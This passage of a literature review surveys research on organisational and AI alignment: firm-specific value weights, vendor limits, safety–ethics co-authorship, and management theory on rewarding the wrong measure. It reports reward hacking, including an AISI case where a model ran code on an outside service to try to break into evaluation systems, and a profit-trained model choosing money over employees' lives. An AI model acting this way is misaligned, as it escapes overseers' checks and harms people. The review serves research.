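| | Prompt | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| | Training | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
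| Non-profit | Target | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| | Prompt | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| | Training | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

For all three firms, training brought the weights closer to the target overall than a prompt did. Foster and Rawski had predicted that the trained weights would be statistically indistinguishable from the targets, but eight of the 12 still differed significantly, and they report "mixed support". In the non-profit version, the target weight for employees was 0.40. The untrained model was already at 0.38, and training reduced this to 0.24.

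The prompts were also less neutral than their labels suggest. In the first experiment, the sample scenario described the organisation's goal as balancing the interests of different stakeholders. In the second, the sample prompt for a profit-maximising firm ended with an instruction to explain why shareholder returns should always come first. If the other prompts did the same, it is striking that the model still gave employees a weight of 0.41.

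Foster and Rawski acknowledge that real managers seldom know how a decision will affect each group, let alone in dollars. They add that organisations often work out their values through argument, so leaders may be unable to supply the weights in advance.

### What the vendor has already decided

A firm that rents a commercial model usually cannot retrain it as Foster and Rawski did. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a draft by a researcher at the Bank for International Settlements, examines what such a firm can still change. The "feasible set" is the range of recommendations a firm can get from a model through prompts and other local adjustments. The vendor determines this range through alignment training, and the firm can neither see nor renegotiate its limits.

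Park measures how far a model must move from its default to reverse a recommendation. If it gives the default with probability p, the smallest shift that makes the alternative equally likely is:

minimum shift = −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

This is 0.51 for a model that gives the default 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. A firm therefore has much more trouble changing a near-certain recommendation than a merely likely one.

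Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing while monitoring the level or stop to find the source. Stopping is the option that fits vendors' published safety aims. Park then repeated each question with one of three added pressures: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis or strong competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the safer or more ethical option switched to the other in most of 50 answers.

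| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured the safer or more ethical option at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

No model with alignment training reversed itself on physical safety or honesty. GPT-5 mini reversed itself in 78% of cases involving harm to third parties and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%, so a firm's choice of vendor affects which recommendations it can get.

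The comparison between the two versions of Llama is weaker evidence than it appears, because alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions. Before that training, the model chose the safer or more ethical option in 49% of its answers, about the rate expected from random choice. It may have seemed flexible partly because it did not understand the question well.

Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem. But the added pressures gave the models a reason to take the risk and no evidence that the risk was small. An adviser who still recommends stopping production after learning that the company is nearly bankrupt may be right. A better test would add information that should change the answer, such as a laboratory report tracing the contamination to a faulty sensor.

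Park also asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups in eight business decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The rankings overall stayed about as uneven as before, so the training had changed which groups the model favoured without making it neutral.

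Foster and Rawski studied the same trained version of Llama and found that it gave consumers the least weight of any group, whereas customers came first most often in Park's rankings. Foster and Rawski's task involved choices with dollar amounts, while Park's involved ranking written requests. The disagreement suggests that a model's priorities depend heavily on how someone asks about them, so a firm that ran only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

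### Reasoning as the organisation does

A model can also make the same decisions as an organisation for different reasons. In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a paper for a workshop at a machine learning conference, Niklas Weller of the University of St. Gallen and Emilio Barkett of Columbia University compare how organisations and models weigh the facts of a case. Their method comes from psychologists' research on expert judgement.

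The researchers list the facts of each case in a large set of past decisions and estimate statistically how strongly each fact influenced the outcome. They do the same for a model's decisions on the same cases and compare the two sets of weights. A score of 1 means that the relative weights are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. In an invented example, a bank gives repayment history a weight of 0.8 and time in a job 0.6. A model with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would score 0.96. A model that counted a long time in a job against applicants, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6, would score 0.28.

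Weller and Barkett first examined 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84, and neither price nor general ability explained the differences. Models with higher scores predicted the court's decisions better. When Weller and Barkett told the models which facts had mattered most to the court, three models with lower scores improved significantly. But the estimated weights captured only part of the court's reasoning, so a high score does not show that a model reasons like a judge.

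The results were very different for 1,000 German consumer credit decisions from a dataset published in 1994. On a subset with equal numbers of good and bad risks, five models scored between −0.25 and 0.06, with accuracy between 44% and 54%, about the same as guessing. One model approved 5.5% of applicants and another approved 68%.

It is also unclear whether models with better scores were more accurate on the credit cases. Weller and Barkett report a correlation of 0.77, which falls to 0.36 when one model is excluded, while the conference's listing for *Whose Alignment?* gives 0.15.

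The bank's past decisions had depended partly on the applicant's sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. When the models learned how the bank had weighed each fact, they relied more on legitimate facts, such as the state of the applicant's bank account, but did not rely more on these protected characteristics. Four of the five models gave foreign-worker status less weight than before.

Safety training may have prevented a firm from getting discriminatory decisions here, which would be an example of Park's feasible set serving the public interest. Weller and Barkett are careful not to claim this. The models were so poor at the task that they may have been unable to adopt the bank's policy for reasons unrelated to ethics.

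### Choosing a perspective

Before a firm can align a model, it has to decide what role the model should play. In the preprint *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) treat this as a question of business ethics. They work at Boston Consulting Group, Google, LMU Munich and an ethics institute at Oxford. They argue that AI assistants have built-in perspectives that influence how colleagues treat each other, so a firm that wants to control its culture must choose those perspectives deliberately. They propose three strategies.

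If a manager wants to launch a product early, a supportive assistant, trained on the company's values and goals, would help plan the deadlines and perhaps warn about burnout. An adversarial assistant would point out risks to users' privacy or remind the manager that the team already has two other deadlines. A diverse assistant would present the perspectives of investors, employees, customers and the environment, and leave the manager to weigh them.

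Broestl and colleagues describe a drawback of each strategy. A supportive assistant may flatter its users and make bad leadership look reasonable. If an adversarial assistant raises every objection, employees may lose the habit of doing so themselves. A diverse assistant can delay decisions and give managers an excuse when things go wrong. They recommend the supportive strategy for established companies with strong ethical governance, the adversarial one for companies that want growth and change, and the diverse one where the stakes are high and stakeholders' values legitimately differ.

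This advice is plausible but untested, and part of it may be backwards. A company with weak ethical governance most needs an adversarial assistant, but its leaders are probably the least likely to choose one.

A firm also inherits choices that other organisations made. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026), a preprint written for a computing venue, proposes a way to examine those choices. Both authors are at Western University in Canada, Isam Faik at its business school. They use the theory of institutional logics from organisation studies, according to which what counts as rational and legitimate differs between institutions such as the market, the state, the professions and the corporation.

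An analyst would start with decisions such as who rates a model's answers, how much the raters earn and what happens when they disagree. OpenAI's use of outside firms to recruit InstructGPT's contractors suggests a market logic. A hospital that let a medical association choose the raters would be following a professional logic. Sarkar and Faik also suggest conducting interviews and counting telling phrases, such as "return on investment", in company documents. Counting phrases is the least reliable of these methods because a company can choose its words to hide its reasons. The analyst would then examine how the finished system may disrupt institutions that had no part in designing it, and what harm could follow.

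### The firm and everyone else

A model that does exactly what its firm wants may be misaligned with everyone else. If the credit models had copied the old German decisions perfectly, they would have been well aligned with the bank, and foreign workers would have faced the same prejudice as before.

Foster and Rawski respond by adding the welfare of employees, consumers and the public to the formula, so that the model must take it into account. The weights are explicit, so those groups can dispute them. But the firm chooses the weights, and the profit-maximising firm that Foster and Rawski describe sets three of them to zero.

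They also asked each version of the model whether to divert a trolley from a box containing $10,000 of shareholders' profit onto a track where two poorly performing employees were tied up. The version trained for profit saved the money in all 20 runs, and the others never did. It also scored higher than the untrained model for psychopathy on a personality questionnaire. The 20 runs are little more than one answer repeated, since the researchers had removed nearly all randomness. The scenario is also deliberately extreme. Still, the preference for profit carried over to a choice about people's lives, even though the training covered only wages, prices and public benefits. Foster and Rawski leave such unintended consequences to future research.

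Weller and Barkett accept that someone could use their method to align a model with a discriminatory organisation, but think it better to expose this risk than to leave it hidden. They want models to adopt an organisation's legitimate policies and resist illegitimate ones. Someone outside the organisation then has to define "legitimate". Anti-discrimination law partly defines it for credit decisions, but many other business decisions have no comparable standard.

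Broestl and colleagues warn that firms could choose whichever strategy supports what they already planned to do, and they encourage a pluralistic approach. However, even their adversarial assistant works within the firm's values. In a company that prizes "brutal honesty", it might ask whether a remark was really honest, but not whether the company should be less brutal.

Grote and colleagues consider the people affected by AI decisions, such as job applicants, only indirectly. They also set aside a system's purpose and describe the conditions under which its intended use is likely to succeed. They argue that developers who must answer for outcomes may be less likely to build harmful systems. That depends on who holds them to account, because a developer who answers only to the customer has an incentive to build what the customer wants, even if it is harmful.

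Park sees the vendor's limits mainly as a problem for firms, but accepts that they can be beneficial in some areas. People who eat the food plant's products have good reason to want a model that keeps recommending a halt to production. But neither they nor the plant's managers chose the vendor's limits, and the managers remain responsible for the decision. By Grote and colleagues' definition, managers who rely on such a model are accountable for a recommendation they have little control over. The proposed remedy is to negotiate with the vendor, but the people who eat the food would probably not take part.

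## Who cites and works with whom

Scholars in the four disciplines and AI safety researchers now use the same term, but this doesn't show that they read each other's papers or work together. Two large studies measure contact between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and present harms and publish mainly at the FAccT and AIES conferences. Neither study measures how often AI safety researchers and scholars in IS, HCI, STS or management research cite each other.

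AI ethics research draws on STS and overlaps with HCI, so the two studies are somewhat relevant to both. They provide little evidence about IS and management research because they did not cover either field's journals and conferences, so the reference lists of individual papers are more informative there.

### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and secure machine learning between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias".

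In a test on papers they had sorted by hand, this search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also returned many irrelevant ones. So they had a language model read each title and abstract and reject papers mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller used the same terms to label each paper. They divided the number of safety terms it matched by the number of terms it matched from both lists. They called a paper "pure" if it scored 1 (only safety terms) or 0 (only ethics terms), and "mixed" if it scored in between. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and the rest mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

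Some of the terms are odd choices. "Testing" and "validation" count as safety terms, although researchers throughout machine learning test and validate their models. "Value-sensitive design" counts as an ethics term, so an HCI paper on it would count towards ethics if it appeared at one of the 12 conferences.

In the resulting network, a tie joins two authors who have written at least one of these papers together. Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. Imagine a network with ten ties:

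- five join two safety authors
- three join two ethics authors
- two join a safety author and an ethics author

Eight of the ten ties are within a group, so overall homophily is 80%. Five of the seven ties involving a safety author are within safety (71%), and three of the five involving an ethics author are within ethics (60%). Both group figures are lower than the overall figure because the two ties between the groups are included in each group's total but counted only once in the overall total.

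Roytburg and Miller excluded authors with only one paper in the collection from the real network, because including so many of them would have made it too sparse to analyse. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

A high figure can arise by chance, for instance if nearly everyone belongs to one group. To check for this, Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels 1,000 times, keeping all the ties in place, and recalculated homophily each time. They report that the real figure was significantly higher than the shuffled ones. They don't give the shuffled average, but with two groups of about equal size it would be close to 50%. The real figure was also significantly higher in a second comparison, where they kept each author's label and number of ties but randomised whom the ties led to.

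The comparison with shuffled labels exaggerates the divide somewhat. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its terms count towards both their labels, so the labels tend to match even if neither author cares which field the other belongs to. Suppose two authors have each written two papers, including one together, and chose between two topics for each paper by tossing a coin. If another toss settles the label of anyone with one paper on each topic, the two labels will match 62.5% of the time rather than 50%. A fairer test would ignore the joint paper when labelling the people who wrote it. The gap between 62.5% and 83.1% suggests that a real divide would remain, though the example is much simpler than the network.

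The two groups are also less distinct than they appear. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on safety or on ethics, but 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, with terms from both fields. The calculation must include these mixed authors, because homophily would otherwise be 100%. If a safety-only author and an ethics-only author shared a paper, any term the paper matched would give one of them a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to the side that most of their terms came from. If so, many of the collaborations "within safety" involve people who have also worked on ethics.

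### Bridges between the groups

To see who connects the two groups, Roytburg and Miller also found the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. Their results table shows that the 5% of authors with the most ties appeared on 88.1% of these chains. In the abstract, however, they attribute more than 85% of the connections to "5% of papers" rather than authors, and they do the same in the abstract of the version published the following July (Roytburg and Miller, 2026).

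Contact between the fields does depend on a few people, as they conclude, but this would be almost as true of any two groups in this network. With shuffled labels, the best-connected 5% still appeared on 86.4% of the chains, because someone with a hundred co-authors lies on many of the shortest chains between other people, whatever their fields. The split between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points to that figure.

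A different test gives better evidence that well-connected authors link the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 authors with the most ties, homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8%, and when they removed 400, it reached 90.7%. These authors apparently collaborate across fields more than others do.

Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. Such chains connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to each other. Ethics research in this collection looks more like many small teams with few links between them than a single closed group.

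Roytburg and Miller based all of these findings on co-authorship rather than citations, because a citation can be critical, polite or incidental, while writing a paper together is clearly collaboration. They acknowledge that their results measure social and institutional separation, and that ideas may spread between people who never work together. For example, a sociologist who reads every paper on reward hacking but writes only with other sociologists would have no tie to safety research in a co-authorship network.

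### Who refers to whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of papers, which is closer to a study of citations. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The ethics papers are everything AIES and FAccT had published since 2018. Safety research has no comparable conferences, so for the safety papers they extended an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with work, including preprints, by 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers.

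Whether a paper counts as ethics depends on the conference where it appeared, so the AIES version of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts is an ethics paper, although IS scholars cite it as a source on alignment.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, whether or not it agrees with them. Integration measures how far it brings the two fields together.

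| Score | Engagement | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never mentions the other field | Keeps to its own field's terms, or treats the other field only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites the other field in passing | Touches on topics or techniques from both fields in passing |
| 3 | Discusses the other field's positions, or makes the tension between the fields a major thread | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
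| 4 | Makes the other field's positions, or the relationship between the fields, its central topic | Builds a framework, method or proposal that serves both fields |

They treated a score of 3 or 4 as high, which gives four combinations. The counts below leave out 19 papers whose full text was not available online.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
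| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Ethics papers made up 26 of the 32 papers classed as confrontation. Some of these argue that attention to future existential threats hides the harm done by existing systems. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to be classed as coexistence, which means they present the other field's concerns alongside their own without discussing that field's positions.

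Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage", but the scales behind their 95.4% figure can't detect a refusal. A paper that tests an image classifier on blurred photographs may have no reason to discuss AI ethics, but it still counts as disengaged. So does a paper that cites several works from the other field in its introduction, because passing references score only a 2. The study also doesn't compare other pairs of neighbouring fields, so it can't show whether this level of disengagement is unusual. Most papers on databases probably don't discuss the positions of people who design operating systems, even though there is no schism between the two fields.

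How often papers mention the other field at all is a more useful measure for tracing a borrowed term. In this sample, 25% of ethics papers referred to safety research and 40% of safety papers referred to ethics research, usually only in passing. Among papers that mentioned the other field, ethics papers were about six times as likely as safety papers to confront it.

Safety and ethics papers can cover related subjects even when they don't engage with each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made a list of risks and remedies for each field and classified all the papers with both lists. Among safety papers that were disengaged from ethics, 28% of the categories came from the ethics list, and among ethics papers disengaged from safety, 17% came from the safety list.

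### A language model as judge

Reading 3,536 papers in full would have taken people a very long time, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to score them. They chose four-point scales because a scale with a middle value would have let the model default to the middle in uncertain cases.

To check the scores, they rated 272 papers themselves, made up of the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare categories and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is only fair to moderate agreement.

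They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. They later call this independent verification, but the revised scores were not independent of the model, because its reasons had influenced them. The lower kappas from before the revision are the better guide to how well the scales work. All of these kappas are for the two scores, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no agreement figure for the model's judgement of whether a paper mentions the other field, which the 75% and 60% depend on.

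Errors are unlikely to overturn the main result. Even if the model had classified all 100 randomly chosen disengaged papers correctly, a sample of that size could not rule out an error rate of up to about 3% in the whole group. An error rate of 3% would mean about 100 misclassified papers and would lower the disengaged share from 95.4% to about 93%. Comparisons among the three rare groups are less secure, because adding 100 papers could nearly triple the number classed as critical bridging.

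### Where the fields meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the remedies discussed in safety and ethics papers and found that the two groups deal with each other most directly on value alignment. The relevant category is normative and moral reasoning in the ethics list and reward modelling in the safety list. Reward modelling includes the kind of preference training behind InstructGPT.

| Subject of the paper | Critical bridging | Radical confrontation | Disengagement |
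|---|---|---|---|
| Normative and moral reasoning | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| Reward modelling and learning | 25% | 38% | 10% |
| Robustness and resistance to attack | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Papers in the first column typically apply a safety method to an ethical problem, for instance by training a reward model to represent the values of several groups. Papers in the second column often reject that step on the grounds that it may not be possible to combine disputed values into a single target. So value alignment is the main topic on which safety and ethics research both meet and conflict. The percentages represent few papers (38% of the confrontation group is 12 papers), and one of the two researchers assigned all the categories from titles and abstracts alone.

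This helps explain why the word "alignment" reached other disciplines more easily than the rest of the safety vocabulary. Someone trained in philosophy, sociology or design can take a position on whose values a system should follow without knowing how engineers defend a model against malicious inputs. None of the 91 papers with high engagement dealt with defending models against such inputs.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate framing because its meaning is still unclear, though they call it a natural candidate for bridging the two communities. More contact is likely in that work, which includes Lazar and Nelson's appeal in *Science* and much of what followed it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also looked only at formal papers, so they miss arguments on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where the two communities often meet.

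### Social theory in alignment research

AI researchers can also draw on the social sciences. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* reviews work from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language technology research. It gives some evidence of how often researchers in that field use social theory when they write about alignment.

The review started with 37,260 abstracts and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two keywords from a list that included "alignment", "value", "moral" and "preferences". Automatic sorting by topic reduced these to 790. Three people read the titles and abstracts, judged 497 to be about alignment, and kept the 281 that dealt with text and had a social aspect. For many of these, the readers could not tell from the abstract what behaviour the researchers wanted from the model, and "underspecified" became the most common label.

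The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as optimising for people's preferences. These papers took ratings as given, as OpenAI did with its contractors' rankings, and rarely drew on any theory of why people prefer what they do.

The review looked most closely at 66 papers about values, morals or culture, where social theory would be most useful. It gives no totals, but counting the papers it names produces this division:

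| How the paper defines its central concept | Papers |
|---|---|
| With a well-known theory | 24 |
| With some link to a theory, but a definition specific to the paper's method or setting | 8 |
| Loosely | 34 |

A little over a third of these 66 papers had a firm basis in social theory. The share among all 281 is probably lower, because the 66 were the most likely to need one. Papers on morals had a firm basis most often, with 11 in the first row and 10 in the last. Papers on values had 7 in the first row and 14 in the last.

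A researcher in the first row might give a language model a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's values, and compare the model's answers with those of real populations. A researcher in the last row might train a model on whichever answers raters preferred and call the result alignment with human values. The review recommends keeping the phrase "human values" for work that can justify the step from preferences to values. Using a theory of values doesn't guarantee a valid measurement, though, since a questionnaire that measures something stable in people may not do so in a language model.

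These theories come mostly from psychology and from surveys that compare countries. Common ones include Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, and moral foundations theory, which describes the concerns behind people's moral judgements. All of them have categories that researchers can turn into scores. STS has few such theories. Fujimura's account of how scientists align their tasks, for instance, has no scale for rating a model. One of the eight papers in the middle row examines whether models comply with an organisation's stated values, a subject that management scholars also study.

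Alignment researchers read social science, but they seem to prefer the parts that are easy to measure. The review can't establish this for the whole field because it covers only one archive and one kind of technology. Its keyword search would also miss papers that used social theory without alignment vocabulary.

### Four papers and their sources

Reference lists show what scholars in the four disciplines had read, or at least chose to cite. The cases here are four papers from earlier sections, two from IS, one from HCI and one from management research. They are not a representative sample, and none comes from STS. At least some critics close to STS know the technical literature well, since Smart and colleagues examined 94 alignment papers.

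The table sorts the sources of three of the papers. The last column counts work from IS journals and conferences for the first two papers and from management journals for the third.

| Paper | Sources in the list | Technical papers on alignment or safety | Philosophical, popular or policy texts on AI safety | Work from the paper's own discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Nikou (IS) | 24 | 0 | 6 | 17 |
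| Kaltenpoth and Müller (IS) | 80 | About 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Grote and colleagues (management) | 142 | 0 | 2 | About 40 |

Han and Nikou cited mainly information systems (IS) research, their own discipline. Their reference list omits some of the 25 IS journal articles they reviewed, so a full list would include an even larger share of IS work.

Kaltenpoth and Müller wrote after the release of ChatGPT, and their reference list is almost the reverse. It includes OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, earlier work on learning from human preferences, and several surveys of alignment methods. Gabriel's article is the only philosophical source. Only four entries are from IS journals, and two of those are guides to writing literature reviews. Another seven are on agency theory and the economics of information, including Jensen and Meckling's. Most of the rest are about language models in general or the routines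 companies use to deploy machine learning.

Two papers can't establish that IS scholars moved from citing popular books to citing technical papers after 2022, especially since the two have different subjects. Kaltenpoth and Müller advise companies on alignment methods and could hardly do so without citing the technical work on them. Han and Nikou didn't need technical papers for their questions about human values.

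The count of 15 also depends on judgement, partly because "alignment" is ambiguous even in titles. Kaltenpoth and Müller cite *AlignScore*, for example, as a test of helpfulness and of alignment in general, but its subtitle describes a narrower method for evaluating "factual consistency", or whether one text agrees with another. The table therefore leaves it out of the technical alignment papers. Scholars who find technical papers by their vocabulary can easily pick up one that uses the right word in a different sense.

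Grote and colleagues have by far the longest reference list, with 143 entries in the accepted manuscript, including one duplicate. None is a technical paper on alignment. The two clearest items on AI safety are *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio as first author, and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. Some newspaper reports also touch on the subject, including one about a researcher who left OpenAI and said the company put "shiny products" above safety.

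The closest technical sources cover making models interpretable, auditing them, and proving that autonomous systems are safe enough to use, which suits a theory about whether people can understand and influence a system. The reference list omits Russell, Gabriel, and OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. It also omits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, even though Grote and colleagues use Eisenhardt's review of agency theory to explain why accountability brings people's actions into line with an organisation's goals. Work on aligning managers and work on aligning machines were both in print, but this paper draws only on the first.

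Grote and colleagues draw much more on other disciplines that study people and organisations than on AI safety research. About 14 of their sources are from IS journals, eight of them from *MIS Quarterly*. They cite Baird and Maruping on delegation, and two works by Suchman, whose criticism of treating "AI" as a single thing came from STS.

The three papers all use the word "alignment" but draw on nearly separate literatures, two of them within the same discipline. Han and Nikou share only one source with Kaltenpoth and Müller, Gabriel's article. Kaltenpoth and Müller share only one with Grote and colleagues, Eisenhardt's review. Han and Nikou share none with Grote and colleagues.

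The HCI case, a review by Shen and colleagues, draws most openly on AI safety research. They describe the difficulties of alignment largely in that field's terms, distinguishing outer alignment (giving a system the right objective) from inner alignment (getting the system to adopt it). They also cover reward hacking and the difficulty of supervising AI that does work people can't easily check. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they "really desire".

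They draw just as clearly on Gabriel and Russell. For the other half of their framework, in which people adapt to AI, they draw on older research on how technology changes human thinking.

Team composition may explain part of the difference. Shen's team included specialists in machine learning and language processing, whereas Grote's had nobody who builds language models. A co-author from another field can bring in its literature without the others having to search for it. But Kaltenpoth and Müller, both in a business faculty, found the technical papers without such a co-author, mostly through published surveys.

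## What the separation costs each side

Scholars who do not read a neighbouring field may repeat its work, overlook its objections or borrow a theory without learning its limits. Publication dates are enough to document the repetition. The other two effects can mostly only be argued for, because nobody can observe what researchers would have found if they had read the other field.

### One problem, found more than once

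In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" in the *Academy of Management Journal*. Universities, Kerr wrote, hope that professors will teach well but reward them for publications. Society hoped that the directors of orphanages would place children in good homes, but a director's budget, staff and prestige grew with the number of children who stayed. Kerr did not think these people were irrational, since they did what their organisations rewarded. Two of the four causes Kerr listed concern measurement: managers like criteria they can count, and they reward behaviour that is easy to see. The other two are hypocrisy and a preference for what seems fair over what works.

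Machine learning researchers call much the same pattern reward hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case from its own tests. Staff had accidentally misconfigured a test of hacking skills, which made it impossible to solve. The model looked for another way to succeed. It wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

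In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled the pattern mathematically, using an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure well.

Kerr's professor might have ten hours to divide between research (x), which the university counts, and teaching (y), which it does not. If the result is worth √(xy) to the university, neither task is worth anything without the other. An even split yields √(5 × 5) = 5. Spending all ten hours on research yields √(10 × 0) = 0, even though it produces the highest possible research figures.

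Most professors also care about the result to some degree. Suppose this professor's satisfaction is √(xy) plus b for each hour of research, and the professor chooses the split that maximizes it. That split has x = 5 + 5b/√(1 + b²).

| Bonus per hour of research | Hours of research | Hours of teaching | Value to the university, before paying the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
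| 1.33 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Any, if the professor cares only about the bonus | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The research figures improve from row to row while the university gets less. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay even when the employer can measure one task perfectly, provided the employee is willing to do some work without a bonus. They also suggested dividing the jobs, so that some people do the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and others do the rest for a fixed wage.

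Doing more of the measured task can help at first. If the professor starts with only two hours of research, moving to five raises the value from 4 to 5, and only further increases reduce it. Something similar happens when developers train a model against a stand-in for what they want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation first improved performance on the true standard and then reduced it.

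Management research and economics had diagnosed the problem and proposed some remedies decades before anyone trained a chatbot, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield introduced AI researchers to part of this work in 2018. There is evidence that AI researchers rediscovered these ideas, but none showing what they lost by not knowing them earlier. A safety researcher who had read Kerr in 2015 would have expected reward hacking, but would still have had to work out how it arises in a neural network and how to detect it.

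### An employee and a trained model

The analogy explains why greater effort or intelligence doesn't solve the problem, since a more capable agent pursues the measured task more effectively. It also explains how the problem can arise without malice. But Holmström and Milgrom take the employee's aims as given. In their model, the employer knows roughly how much the employee values money and dislikes effort, and designs the pay accordingly.

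Developers cannot start out knowing a model's aims, because training helps to form whatever aims it has, and the same reward can produce different ones. Großmann describes "goal misgeneralization", in which a model remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Developers could not tell from the terms of a pay scheme which goal a model had learned.

A fixed wage also has no close counterpart in model training, because a model that gets the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from it. A professor on a flat salary, by contrast, still knows what the university wants. The advice that carries over is to weaken one reward relative to others.

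In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026), a philosopher at Durham University, argues that people bring their own values to any relationship, whereas an AI system has only the objective that people program. On this account, conflict arises because nobody can write that objective completely and correctly. The explanation is too simple, because a model may learn something other than its written objective and still score well in training. LaCroix treats this possibility as a case of people lacking information. Better information would expose the wrong aim, but someone would still have to correct it.

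In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) take the analogy further. They treat an action and its reward as a contract that a model implicitly accepts or rejects, where rejection means the model does not settle on the desired output. But a model that fails to learn has not refused anything, unlike an employee who turns down a job, who can explain why and ask for better terms. They also count "jailbreaking", in which a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards, as an example of reward hacking. The user does the exploiting in jailbreaking, usually after training, so "reward hacking" now covers two failures that need different remedies.

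Economic theory also needs changes before it fits AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that classic models of delegation assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for an AI system. In the paper's model, the principal is uncertain about the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its "reach", meaning the options and problems available to the agent.

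One of their examples involves two equally likely states of the world and two options. Each option yields 1 in one state and −1 in the other, so a person who guesses gains nothing on average. An AI that gives the true state a probability of 80% or 90% will choose correctly in both states, so delegating yields 1. If we add to their example that the AI diverts 0.3 of every gain to a purpose of its own, the person still gets 0.7 and is better off delegating, much as investors accept an adviser's fees.

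Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment, whereas handing over one kind of decision may make sense with much less alignment. Having options that people lack can count for or against delegating to an AI, since those options may include sophisticated manipulation. They model agents as having consistent beliefs and preferences, which language models may not have. Still, their analysis combines a question that IS scholars ask (when should people delegate to software?) with one from safety research (what if nobody knows the software's goals?).

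### Well-trained models in a badly run team

Safety researchers mostly test one model at a time, while companies increasingly use several together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single models with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. (Most of them work at Anthropic, and this Shen is not the one who led the HCI review.)

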